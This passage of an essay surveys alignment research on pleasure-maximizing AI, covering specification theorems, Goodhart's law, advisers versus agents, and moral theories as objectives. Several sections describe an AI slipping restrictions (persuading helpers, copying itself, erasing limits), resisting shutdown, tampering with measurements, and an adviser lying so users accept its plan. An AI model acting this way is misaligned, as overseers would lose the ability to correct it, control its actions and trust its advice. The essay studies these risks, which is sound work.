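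This simplified case assumes that a policy picked at random is more likely to end safely than an outcome picked at random. The mathematics only works out the consequences of that assumption. The example of the robot that falls over makes the assumption plausible, since most ways of behaving accomplish nothing.

For the energy grid, an outcome is an entire history of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that writing down a single history might take terabytes. Any one history is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan containing millions or billions of histories, which would be hopeless to write.

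But the formula gives such enormous totals only if nearly all outcomes are worthless. The table shows what the formula requires with a safety threshold of 0.5 and various invented values for the other quantities.

| Primordial level | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
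| 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | 1 in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

The first three amounts would fit on a phone. The last requires a primordial level of one divided by a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. A level that low might be right if an outcome could be any string of data, since nearly all strings are gibberish. But many of the gibberish histories could never happen on a real grid, so a designer doesn't need to rule them out.

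The theorem's assumptions rule out this reply. It assumes that the designer's wishes are independent of what is attainable, so attainable outcomes are no better on average than impossible ones. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same probability distribution. Learning that one outcome is good is then no evidence about any other, however similar. If the designer approves of a history in which the grid runs smoothly, the agent can't infer that they would approve of the same history with one log entry a second later.

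A second theorem relaxes the assumption about similar outcomes. It sorts outcomes into groups, where all the outcomes in a group have the same true reward but different groups are still independent. The formula is the same, except that it uses the probability that the agent could bring about at least one outcome in a group. If a group contains a million outcomes and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent. The designer would then need 1.6 times the divergence, compared with a million times under the first theorem.

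Marklund and colleagues avoid this result by considering a case in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which leaves the multiplier in the millions. This assumption is reasonable for nearly identical histories, but much less so for a broad group such as "histories in which the lights stay on and nobody dies", which an agent could bring about in countless ways. The researchers say that real similarities will probably never fit their model exactly, and they leave other kinds of generalization to future work. Their proof applies to a world in which human wishes have very little pattern, much less than they have in ours.

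### The gain from limited capability

If a designer can't supply enough bits, the only other option in the model is to make the agent less capable. Marklund and colleagues call their third theorem "Goldilocks' Law" because the limit on capability has to be just right. The agent starts with a random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalized for moving away from it. λ (lambda) sets how much the proxy reward counts against this penalty. At λ = 0, the agent ignores the proxy and chooses at random, and as λ rises it behaves more like the unlimited agent.

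To find the solution, the agent multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λr), where r is the policy's expected proxy reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two policies start out equally likely and differ by one point of expected proxy reward, the agent chooses the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99.99 percent of the time at λ = 10.

According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only conditions are that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others. The safety threshold is never above the contemporary value, so an agent limited in this way does useful work and avoids catastrophe.

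The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. When the agent leans slightly toward policies with higher proxy rewards, the noise pushes it in no particular direction, but the true reward component pushes it toward better policies. The proof considers only the first tiny increase in λ above zero. It guarantees some improvement, possibly very small, but doesn't show how to find the best λ. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists. A real proxy with a systematic error, such as a count of outages, might not improve anything.

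### What "maximize pleasure" tells the agent

The phrase "maximize pleasure" has 17 characters, so at eight bits each it can convey at most 136 bits about what the designer wants. Even the smallest requirement in the table is about 4 million bits, so if the theorem applied, the phrase would fall short by a factor of roughly 30,000.

A longer definition of pleasure would not necessarily help. A thousand pages on its brain chemistry would make the objective far more precise, but only the details that bear on what the designer wants would be useful. Such a definition could exclude counterfeit pleasures and still contain almost no information about whether people want to stay alive, keep their friends or find things out for themselves.

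If a designer wants only pleasure, the proxy is the same as the true reward, so the unlimited agent produces the best possible outcome by that designer's standards, even if it turns everyone into hedonium. The model defines catastrophe by the designer's own wishes, so we can't use it to judge whether hedonism is true. Its warning applies only to people who use pleasure as a stand-in for a longer list of things they care about.

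The theorem's conditions also do not hold for such people. Someone who values an evening with a sick friend will also value a similar evening next week, so the true rewards of different outcomes are not independent. What people want also depends on what is attainable, because much of it is more of what they already know, such as food, company and music. For both reasons, a short message can convey more than the theorem allows. The theorem also describes an average over everything a designer might have wanted and every environment the agent might be in, so a particular objective could do much better or much worse in the actual world.

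So the theorem can't show that a pleasure maximizer would be catastrophic. That depends on how far pleasure departs from what people want in the outcomes a strong optimizer would choose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a general version of this problem, Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. They proved that the law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They also distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

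Rare, large errors in an objective matter more as the search gets more powerful. If an objective's score for an outcome is never off by more than 1 point, the highest-scoring outcome is at most 2 points worse than the best one available, no matter how powerful the search. Suppose instead that the objective overrates one outcome in a million by 1,000 points. A system that looks at 100 outcomes has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding one of these, but a system that looks at ten million will almost certainly find several and choose one of them because their scores are so high.

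Pleasure seems to have a long tail of this kind. In ordinary life, the gap between a pleasant evening and a good one is usually small. But total pleasure has no upper limit, so anyone who thinks a universe of hedonium would be nearly worthless must think the objective overvalues it by an astronomical amount. JEREMY's form happened to limit the gap by capping how much each person could add to the total.

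The same arithmetic limits the claim that strong optimization makes any objective dangerous. An objective that was roughly right everywhere would be safe no matter how hard a machine pursued it. But nobody knows how to make an objective roughly right for worlds that no human has ever seen.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's law

Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information a safe objective needs, but they don't model how an agent would come to destroy anything. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson describe such a mechanism in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). The weak version of their "Extinction-level Goodhart's law" is the hypothesis that nearly every goal we could give an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the limit. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

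The weak version of the claim concerns only the limit of extreme optimization. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause a disaster and how this depends on the goal. The weak version could be true even if no system could ever become powerful enough for a disaster to occur, or if some goals became deadly only at far higher levels of power than others. It is also broader than the theorems about outcome-based objectives, since Kovarik and colleagues allow goals based on a moral commitment to certain kinds of action, provided that a system can optimize them.

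They set out a representative argument for the hypothesis, which runs as follows:

- Any attempt to specify our values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of fundamental physics.
- An agent with an imperfect goal will have reason to disrupt its environment, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
- Taken to the extreme, the disruption will kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings to survive. People would also object to the disruption, which might give the agent a reason to kill them first.
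- Restrictions on what the agent may do will fail if it is powerful enough, because the real world offers many ways around them.

The last step matters most to anyone who hopes to keep a pleasure maximizer under control. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate it with a robot whose makers know that it seeks power but find its answers useful, so they draw a chalk circle around it and order it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside the circle to carry out its instructions, perhaps by promising to put them in charge of the Earth. It could build a second robot, which has received no orders, or upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer. It could damage its own cameras so that it no longer sees the chalk, or rub the chalk out. It might even discover an unforeseen way to manipulate human minds and make its makers withdraw the order.

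The argument's second and third steps are the strongest when applied to pleasure, since they hold even for an AI with a flawless definition of pleasure. Kovarik and colleagues remark that executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one. An AI would choose jail only if its designers had already given it a good part of our values. A pleasure maximizer would count the prisoners' pleasure in favor of jail, but the hedonium it could make with the same resources would outweigh that pleasure.

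Each step is plausible, but the argument is informal. Kovarik and colleagues therefore ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to test it. Concepts such as harm could not be basic elements of the model, as they would be if the agent had buttons marked "help" and "harm". The agent would have to be capable of taking apart nearly everything around it, and some outcomes would have to represent human extinction. The model would also need at least one way for the agent to get around restrictions, such as other agents it could manipulate. The model of true and proxy rewards has none of these features; its outcomes are items on a list, each with a score.

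They suspect that a model with all these features would be too complicated for anyone to solve. Experiments might not help either, because a realistic test could require building the dangerous machine. If they are right, the lack of a proof that strong optimization leads to extinction is poor evidence that it is safe, though it is not evidence that it is dangerous.

### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

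Both arguments depend on a fixed objective, an agent powerful enough to get nearly anything it ranks highly, and a world in which most highly optimized outcomes are terrible for us. Critics can reject any of these assumptions.

Marklund and colleagues think the objective need not stay fixed. The designer could watch the agent work and correct it, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. They hope future work will show when continual updating prevents catastrophe, since their theorems don't cover such an agent. Kovarik and colleagues are more doubtful, because an AI that continually learns from human feedback can be understood as maximizing human approval over the long run, which is another fixed objective. Such an AI could do well by manipulating the people who approve, much as Yudkowsky predicted that tiny speakers would replace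 the human praise in Hibbard's proposal. Updating is more promising if the AI treats approval as evidence about what people want, because fake approval would then give it no information.

Some writers have questioned the assumption about power. The philosopher John Danaher, in a post that IEET published, restated the genie story as a formal argument. He thought it uncontroversial that a vastly more powerful being with goals opposed to ours would probably doom us, but controversial to assume that a superintelligent AI would have such power, since its makers might confine it to a "box" or use it only to answer questions. He also noted that the argument treats an AI's goals as separable from its means of acting, which could be questioned in practice. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts on the same law, points out that a person can accept the law and still doubt that AI is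 dangerous if they expect nobody will ever reach the necessary level of optimization.

Others doubt this whole account. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge considerable disagreement about how likely misaligned superintelligence is, citing a talk by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, *Debunking the "dumb superintelligence" myth*, and an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, *AI is easy to control*.

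The third assumption, that most highly optimized outcomes are terrible for us, is the hardest to check. Marklund and colleagues build it into their model as the gap between the primordial and contemporary values. Kovarik and colleagues give a physical argument for it, that people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions and that nothing makes an optimizer preserve those conditions unless its objective requires it. Even a modest goal, such as making sure a coin never lands heads, may lead to a terrible outcome when strongly optimized.

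For most objectives, then, we have to guess what the highest-ranked outcome would look like, but we have a better idea for pleasure because hedonists themselves can work out that human bodies are a poor way to produce it. The claim that a pleasure maximizer would leave no room for humans therefore depends much less on the general theory than the same claim about an arbitrary objective does.

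## The case that a limited advisory role kept the calculators harmless

JEREMY had the same goal as the pleasure maximizer that alignment researchers fear, yet nobody has had reason to fear JEREMY. One explanation is that the program only multiplied and added, while people thought of the options, predicted their effects and carried out the winning option. If this is why it was safe, a calculator built on a terrible theory would be about as harmless as one built on an excellent theory, because a sensible person could ignore either. Danger would begin only when designers had the machine propose options, predict effects or act.

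### Why the Andersons began with advisers

Anderson and colleagues always wanted machines that follow ethical principles themselves, and saw programs that advise people as a good first step. They gave four reasons for starting with advice, all practical.

An adviser can serve a select group of people in a limited number of circumstances. MedEthEx only had to tell a health worker whether to accept a patient's refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The team also expected the public to accept an adviser more easily than a machine that tried to behave ethically, because people would still make the decisions. An adviser can ask its user for information it would struggle to collect itself. Even expert ethicists disagree about some dilemmas, and an adviser can leave those to its user.

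The public may be warier of advisers than the team expected. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that people also distrust utilitarian advisers. That distrust would give some protection against JEREMY's mistakes, since suspicious users are more likely to ignore bad advice.

None of the four reasons concerns the danger of giving a machine more power. Safety was a side effect of convenience, so designers could accept all four and still give the machine more to do once sensors could supply the data and the public had got used to robots. Anderson and colleagues expected the next step, autonomous moral agents, to be more contentious, but they planned to take it.

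### What an agent does that JEREMY didn't

JEREMY compares only the actions that someone types in. The ideal version that Anderson and colleagues imagined would use the same theory and arithmetic but consider every possible action, as hedonistic act utilitarianism requires. If a person can do any of ten things in each hour, a four-hour evening allows 10,000 plans, and a week with 100 waking hours allows 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Users never type in most of these plans because they would never think of them. Secretly drugging the sick friend might well score higher than visiting him, and if it did, a program that considered everything would recommend it.

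The user also decides whose pleasure counts by entering names, and someone planning a party might forget the neighbors. The theory counts everyone affected, so an ideal version would have to list them itself and decide whether to include animals, people not yet born and perhaps digital minds. If it assigned each chicken on a farm a hundredth of a unit of pleasure, a million chickens would add 10,000 units, as much as 6,250 people with JEREMY's top ratings. Many utilitarians would welcome this result, but the user would no longer choose whom to count.

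The ratings that users enter reflect much common sense. A person who types "very pleasurable" usually has an ordinary kind of pleasure in mind and has already ruled out bizarre ones. A machine that gathers its own data loses this filter and has to rely on what sensors can detect, such as smiles or heart rates. It also has a reason to watch people closely, because better information leads to better choices.

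JEREMY would give a low score to ten years of dull work that paid for something wonderful, unless the user included the payoff. An AI that plans many steps ahead can accept an early loss for a larger gain later, so it has reason to acquire money, computers and influence, even though these give nobody much pleasure in themselves. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008 that, without special precautions, an advanced AI would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes this prediction to dispute such categorical claims. Omohundro's reasoning is most plausible for an AI that cares about distant results, and it would apply less to one trained to consider only the near future.

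JEREMY only displays text on a screen, so the user can think over its advice or show it to a friend before acting. When an agent acts on its own, its mistakes take effect before anyone reviews them. If the agent is maximizing pleasure, it will also count review as a loss whenever the reviewer is likely to choose something less pleasant.

Finally, JEREMY does not try to reach a high total. A user could enter top ratings for everyone, but the program has no goal that this would serve and no way to bring it about. An agent that acts to raise a measured quantity may find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to make anyone happy. To do so, it must be able to think of tampering, foresee the benefit and carry it out, so this danger arises only after designers have added several capabilities that JEREMY lacks.

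Any one of these abilities might do little harm by itself. A robot that carried out JEREMY's top choice from a typed list would at worst go to the wrong party, unless someone had typed in a more harmful option. A program that searched every possible evening but could only print its answer would suggest many outrageous plans but could not carry them out. The fear of a pleasure-maximizing agent depends on one machine having all of these abilities.

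### The Utilibot

Real designs do not divide neatly into advisers and agents. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a household robot that would maximize human well-being. Cloos thought robots needed ethics because they were becoming autonomous, and designers can't predict all of their behavior, which arises partly from their surroundings. Homes were also already hazardous, with 12 million nonfatal accidental injuries a year in the United States. He rejected fixed safety rules as a long-term solution and wanted the robot to work out the safest action for itself.

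The first version would look after one person, who would fill in a medical questionnaire and wear a wireless monitor. The robot would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter, and learn when the person usually walked through the kitchen so that it could mop at other times. If the monitor showed signs of a stroke or heart attack, the robot would call an ambulance and give the person an aspirin and oxygen.

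Cloos scored health from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs, with perhaps −800 for a fever of 104°F. He explained that calculating the best single decision is not enough when the result depends on a sequence of decisions, so he added a planner. The planner would treat the household as a set of states, such as "floor wet, person about to enter the kitchen", each with a reward and probabilities for what would follow each possible action. From these, it would calculate the best action in every state the robot might enter.

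Later versions would move closer to hedonism. The second would measure well-being by Bentham's standard of pleasure and pain. It would also advise its owner on health, suggest exercise and listen sympathetically, so it would be both an adviser and an agent. The third would include another person in its calculations, because so much human happiness depends on relationships.

| Ability | JEREMY | Utilibot | Powerful pleasure maximizer |
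|---|---|---|---|
| Finds options | No, the user types them in | From a stored set of tasks | Any it can discover |
| Decides who counts | No, the user enters names | One person, later two | Everyone, perhaps including new minds |
| Gathers data | No | Monitors, questionnaires, questions | By any means |
| Plans ahead | One decision | Sequences of household actions | Years or longer |
| Acts | No | Chores and first aid | Without a fixed limit |
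| Could gain by tampering with measurements | No | In principle | Yes |

The Utilibot has at least a little of everything that JEREMY lacks. Cloos called aspirin and oxygen "non-threatening", but aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and it takes a scan to tell that kind of stroke from one caused by a clot. If the Utilibot only suggested aspirin, someone would have time to ask a doctor. A much stronger optimizer with the first version's objective might keep its owner in bed on constant medication, if that produced better readings than normal activities such as climbing stairs and drinking coffee.

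The robot that Cloos sketched would probably never do this, because confining people to bed was not among its tasks. It would plan and act without its owner's approval and still be no more alarming than other household machines. If that is right, being an agent is not enough to make a pleasure maximizer dangerous, and JEREMY's advisory role was only part of what made it safe. Its narrow range of options mattered at least as much. This is a judgment about a design, since Cloos did not test a robot.

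### Assumptions that hold only for weaker machines

A household robot is safe partly because the people around it are stronger and cleverer than it. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, argued that much of machine ethics implicitly relied on such conditions. They identified four assumptions that suit the near future but may fail for a superintelligence, which they defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

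- Humans design the machine, and it can't change its own design. A superintelligent AI might rewrite itself, so it would need goals that it had no wish to replace. A pleasure maximizer probably meets this requirement, because it would expect a successor with other goals to produce less pleasure. But for the same reason it would want to delete any rule its designers had added to restrain it, such as a rule to ask before acting.
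- Humans are more powerful than the machine, so they can make cooperation worth its while. An AI that could get its way by force would not need to bargain. It would have to want what humanity wants for its own sake.
- Engineers can test the machine in conditions much like those in which it will work. As an AI becomes more capable, its knowledge, surroundings and incentives change, so goals that led to good behavior in tests could later lead to a catastrophe.
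- Development is gradual, with many chances for people to correct mistakes. If AI systems began to design better AI systems in rapid succession, people might lose those chances, and the resulting AI would be free to pursue whatever goals it had at the time.

JEREMY easily meets all four conditions, and the Utilibot nearly does. A superintelligent adviser might meet none of them, even if it only answered questions. The conditions therefore separate weak machines from strong ones, and an adviser could be either.

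Shulman and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Gary Drescher to explain why surroundings matter so much. A "situation-action machine" follows rules for responding to particular stimuli, while a "choice machine" scores possible outcomes and picks the action with the best expected score. A robot with the rule "mop when the floor is dirty" has no representation of what clean floors are for. The rule serves people only because of what houses and their occupants are normally like. If the surroundings change, the rule may become useless or harmful, whereas a choice machine can work out a new way to reach its goal.

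They concluded that a superintelligence would have to be close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's. This recommendation calls for the kind of outcome-based objective that Marklund and colleagues later argued nobody could specify well enough. The paper is only a few pages long and asserts most of its claims without modeling them. The fourth assumption might hold if AI progress stays slow enough for people to keep up, but the other three could fail even then.

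### Where moral theories come apart

Designers who are certain that hedonism is true still have to decide exactly what to program. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton argue in *Which consequentialism?* (2009) that theories that judge actions by their results have many "free variables", on which people's intuitions conflict. For example, according to LessWrong's summary of the paper, hedonistic utilitarians disagree about how much to value each state between pleasure and pain, and all utilitarians have to choose a way to combine different people's welfare, such as adding it up or taking the average.

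JEREMY adds up people's pleasure instead of averaging it, but this made no difference for its users. If the same people exist whichever action we choose, the total and the average rank the actions in the same order, because we divide every total by the same number. The two methods can disagree only when an action changes how many people there are. Ten people with 8 units of pleasure each have a total of 80 and an average of 8, while a thousand people with 1 unit each have a higher total of 1,000 but a lower average of 1. An agent that could create new minds would constantly face choices like this, which don't come up when someone is planning a free evening.

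Weighing pain against pleasure raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent could create 1,000 minds, of which 990 would enjoy 1 unit of pleasure each and 10 would be in agony. A hedonist who thinks such agony is 50 times as bad as the pleasure is good gets 990 − 500 = 490 and approves. One who thinks it is 200 times as bad gets 990 − 2,000 = −1,010 and strongly opposes it. The two would agree about nearly everything in ordinary life.

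Shared intuitions are another reason people who hold different moral theories often behave alike. According to LessWrong's summary, research in psychology and neuroscience suggests that moral decisions come mostly from unconscious intuitions, and that the principles people cite are mostly rationalizations. Someone who professes hedonistic act utilitarianism still has the ordinary aversion to killing. An AI that ran on the explicit theory would lack every intuition its designers forgot to write down. Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics would have to draw on moral psychology as well as philosophy.

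In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) offered a general explanation of why theories that agree in everyday cases disagree in extreme ones. People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness diverge in a similar way. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they say how meaningful their lives are. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. We learn the word "happiness" from clear cases like these, and they don't determine which of the three measures we mean.

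*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* then compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland before splitting toward places at opposite ends of the map, such as Richmond and Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarianism, religion and rule-based ethics all tell us to give to charity and not to steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would have us singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander notes that each theory's ideal world is abominable according to the others.

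On this account, JEREMY's advice stayed in line with other moral theories because its users asked about ordinary evenings. One reader of the essay argued that no morality works in every possible world, and that anyone who proposes one should also describe the worlds where it works and explain how we can stay within them. An advisory role helps with this by letting people choose the questions, but it isn't enough. The Andersons found that hedonistic act utilitarianism conflicted with the judgment of expert ethicists even at the hospital bedside, in situations that nurses face every week.

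### Oracles and tools

If a limited role kept JEREMY safe, perhaps the same role would make a far more powerful AI safe. Alignment researchers call an AI that only answers questions an "oracle". The closely related idea of "tool AI" apparently comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces his use of the term to 2011. He criticized the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but leaves the driving to him.

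*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some high-scoring alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might produce two plans, one to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, while a person using a tool could read both and choose. Similarly, a tool that maximized pleasure might rank hedonium first, and its user could reject it.

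Limiting an AI to giving advice works as long as people understand the advice. A powerful adviser would be most useful for plans that nobody could have invented, and people might be unable to check those plans. A plan for making hedonium might begin with an order for unusual factory equipment. After years of excellent advice, users might well place the order, and they would then be doing the work that an AI agent would otherwise have done.

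What the adviser maximizes also matters. It could rank plans by how much pleasure they would produce if someone carried them out, as JEREMY does, or it could choose its words by how much pleasure saying them would produce.

| Message to the user | Pleasure if followed | Chance the user follows it | Expected pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium, described honestly | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Better hospitals, described honestly | 50 | 90% | 45 |
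| Hedonium, described as better hospitals | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |

An adviser that only ranks plans would put hedonium first and describe it accurately, and people would almost always reject its advice. If its objective also covered the effects of its own speech, speaking would become a way of acting, and it would lie to get the plan accepted. Designers could build this dishonest kind by accident if they rewarded an adviser in training whenever its advice turned out well. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists similar ways an oracle could go wrong, such as manipulating its users into asking easy questions or changing the world to make it easier to predict.

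*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that an adviser could be dangerous without wanting anything. Its example is a fictional text-prediction model with no memory, plans or goals of its own. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and then runs all the code. This program is a simple agent, and the model designed it because an agent is a good way to get a lot of paperclips.

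In the story, the user reads the program, sees what it would do and doesn't run it. The essay then describes what might happen if he had run it. Copies of the program multiply across the local computers, some of them begin to coordinate, and together they become a self-improving system devoted to paperclips. The essay attributes the damage to the search for very good answers, and treats agents as the way that search causes it.

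But the user's refusal also supports the case for advisers, since one person who understood a few lines of code was enough to prevent the disaster. The essay concedes that refusing would be much harder if the system were trying to get the program run. One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger* disagreed that a system's optimization power is unrelated to whether it is an agent, and complained that the essay presented an intuition as an argument. *Agents are dangerous* holds that optimization is potentially dangerous but that agents are more likely to be, partly because they can give themselves more optimization power. An adviser can't do this by buying more computers if nobody follows its advice.

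Both sides could accept that an adviser is safer than an agent with the same objective and search ability. How much safer depends largely on the person who decides whether to follow the advice. Anyone who doubted JEREMY's advice to visit a sick friend could check the total of 1.1 by hand. Nobody could do that for a plan with a million steps, and a user who can only approve such a plan provides little more protection than an agent's power switch.

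## Would another ethical theory be safe in the same agent?

If people can't check a powerful adviser's plans, much depends on the theory that ranks them. Suppose engineers have built a strong optimizer and can give it any moral theory as its objective. If the pleasure maximizer is dangerous because of hedonism, some other theory should be much safer in the same machine.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* tries several candidates by asking what an agent with the Golem Genie's power and literalness would do with them.

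### Suffering, desires and rules

Negative utilitarianism aims to minimize suffering instead of maximizing pleasure. A strong optimizer with this objective would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly, because an empty world has no suffering and therefore gets the highest possible score. It could do this without inventing anything as exotic as hedonium. In one respect this objective is worse than maximizing pleasure, since a hedonistic AI would at least prefer one happy person to an empty world.

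An AI could instead aim to satisfy people's desires. It might build a utopia that catered to everyone's current wishes, but Muehlhauser and Helm think it could satisfy desires more fully by rewiring our brains so that we wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. Rewiring would remove two obstacles to satisfying people's desires. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and no world can satisfy someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. Desires also conflict, as when two runners both want to win the same race.

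In any machine, rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation. A robot that must never harm a human has no permissible option if everything it could do, including nothing, would harm someone. With a strong optimizer, designers must also decide where to put the rules. If they add them outside the AI's goals, the rules are obstacles to those goals, and the AI could delete them from its code or build another machine without them. If designers make the rules part of its goals, they have to define "harm" and "human". An AI that took harm to mean pain signals in the nervous system might shut those signals off.

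Muehlhauser and Helm are equally wary of machines that learn principles from examples, like the Andersons' MedEthEx, because a strong optimizer would create situations unlike any in its training.

Each of these verdicts takes about a paragraph, and many other theories are left untested, including rule utilitarianism, theories of virtue, Kant's ethics and the duties that the Andersons took from Ross. Muehlhauser and Helm expect Kant's ethics to fail as well, and they invite readers to test the others.

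### The case for preference utilitarianism

On the Reducing Suffering website, Caspar Oesterheld defends preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy the preferences of everyone affected and is closely related to the desire theory. He thinks it is the easiest theory to formalize and the least likely to go badly wrong. He rejects hedonism because he sees no way to define pleasure or pain for an arbitrary mind without referring to what that mind prefers. Preferences are easier to define for any kind of agent, because we can think of an agent as something that acts toward certain ends.

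His main argument addresses a type of objection that people raise against every theory in a powerful machine. They say that applying the theory strictly would lead to some outcome "and nobody wants that". If nobody wants the outcome, a preference utilitarian AI has a reason not to bring it about. If people want to govern themselves, it will usually let them. If people would hate to live in a society that kills one patient to give organs to five others, it won't run hospitals that way. It might even act as though it followed strict duties, because people wanted it to.

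Oesterheld also argues against giving machines duties. Most duty-based theories distinguish what an agent does from what it allows, and what it intends from what it merely foresees. He doubts that anyone can define these distinctions for a machine that may not think in terms of causes and effects as we do. He also thinks the distinctions matter only to the agent. People in the path of a thunderstorm don't care whether it has good intentions, and he thinks we should see a powerful AI the same way. Even an engineer who believes in duties could build a machine that doesn't follow them, because most duty-based theories have no rule about which machines to build.

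The argument works well for outcomes that everyone opposes and less well when other preferences outweigh ours. Oesterheld grants moral standing on a continuous scale, so that mice have weaker preferences than humans, and bacteria weaker ones still. If a bacterium's preferences counted for a trillionth of a person's, the Earth's very roughly 10³⁰ bacteria would together count for as much as 10¹⁸ people, more than a hundred million times the human population. To avoid this result, someone would have to choose a smaller weight.

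A preference utilitarian also has to say whose preferences count when the AI can create new ones. We would object to being rewired, and a preference utilitarian AI would count that objection. But if it also counted the satisfied preferences of beings it created, it could fill the universe with tiny minds that wanted only to go on existing, and their preferences would outweigh ours much as hedonium outweighs human pleasure. An AI that counted only the preferences people have today would not do this, but it would ignore the wishes of anyone born later.

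### Moral machines and safe machines

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a powerful AI with a duty-based ethical theory, or deontology, could still threaten human existence. Deontology looks like a safer choice because many versions of it treat harming people as especially wrong. It is also popular with ethicists, and logicians have already developed formal systems for reasoning about duties.

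He distinguishes a moral AI from a safe one. An AI is morally aligned only if it has principles that can evaluate almost any action in practice, largely guide its behavior, and have a good claim to being called moral. It is safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive, lying chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers who ignore its insults is immoral but safe. An AI that sacrifices many human test subjects for the greater good may be following a respectable moral theory, but it isn't safe.

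When safety and morality conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would choose safety. We can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction, and we can never be certain that an AI has the right moral principles or applies them correctly. He adds that we might have good reasons to resist even a morally flawless AI. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought we would be right to fight wise and benevolent aliens if they concluded that the universe would be better without us.

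D'Alessandro assumes for the sake of argument that engineers can give an AI whatever moral principles they choose. His argument is therefore a fair comparison with the hedonium scenario, in which the AI understands pleasure perfectly and the problem is its goal.

### From avoiding harm to preventing births

Strict deontology forbids certain acts whatever their results, so killing one innocent person is wrong even if it would save a million. Many philosophers find this unacceptable and prefer a moderate version with a harm-benefit asymmetry. On this view, the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for giving someone a similar benefit, but not infinitely stronger. It might be wrong to kill one person to save another, but permissible to kill one to save a million.

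The asymmetry seems harmless, but it leads to an argument for anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. The philosopher David Benatar is its best-known defender. He thinks that most lives are very bad, but D'Alessandro's version doesn't need such a gloomy premise:

1. Having a child causes a person to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming someone, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting them.
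3. Harming is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. The benefits that a child can expect from being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore, having a child is wrong.

Suppose a life will contain 100 units of pleasure and 30 of pain. A hedonistic utilitarian subtracts the pain from the pleasure, gets 70, and approves. A moderate deontologist who counts harms ten times as heavily as benefits gets 100 − 300 = −200 and disapproves, even though the person would probably be glad to be alive. The same weighting strengthens another of Benatar's arguments, which counts the suffering people cause to others.

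Someone could reject the second step on the grounds that parents don't harm a child by causing it to exist, since the child would not otherwise have been better off. Others could say that the benefits of an ordinary life are dramatically greater than its pains. But many philosophers have found some form of the argument convincing, and an AI might too.

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill reach a more sweeping conclusion in their paralysis argument. Suppose you drive to a shop and delay another car by a minute. Its driver gets home slightly later, and because the timing of conception determines which child a couple has, a different child may be born. If so, you have helped cause everything that child and its descendants will suffer, and all the suffering they will cause. Your drive also leads to many benefits, but probably not vastly more than harms, so the asymmetry forbids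 it.

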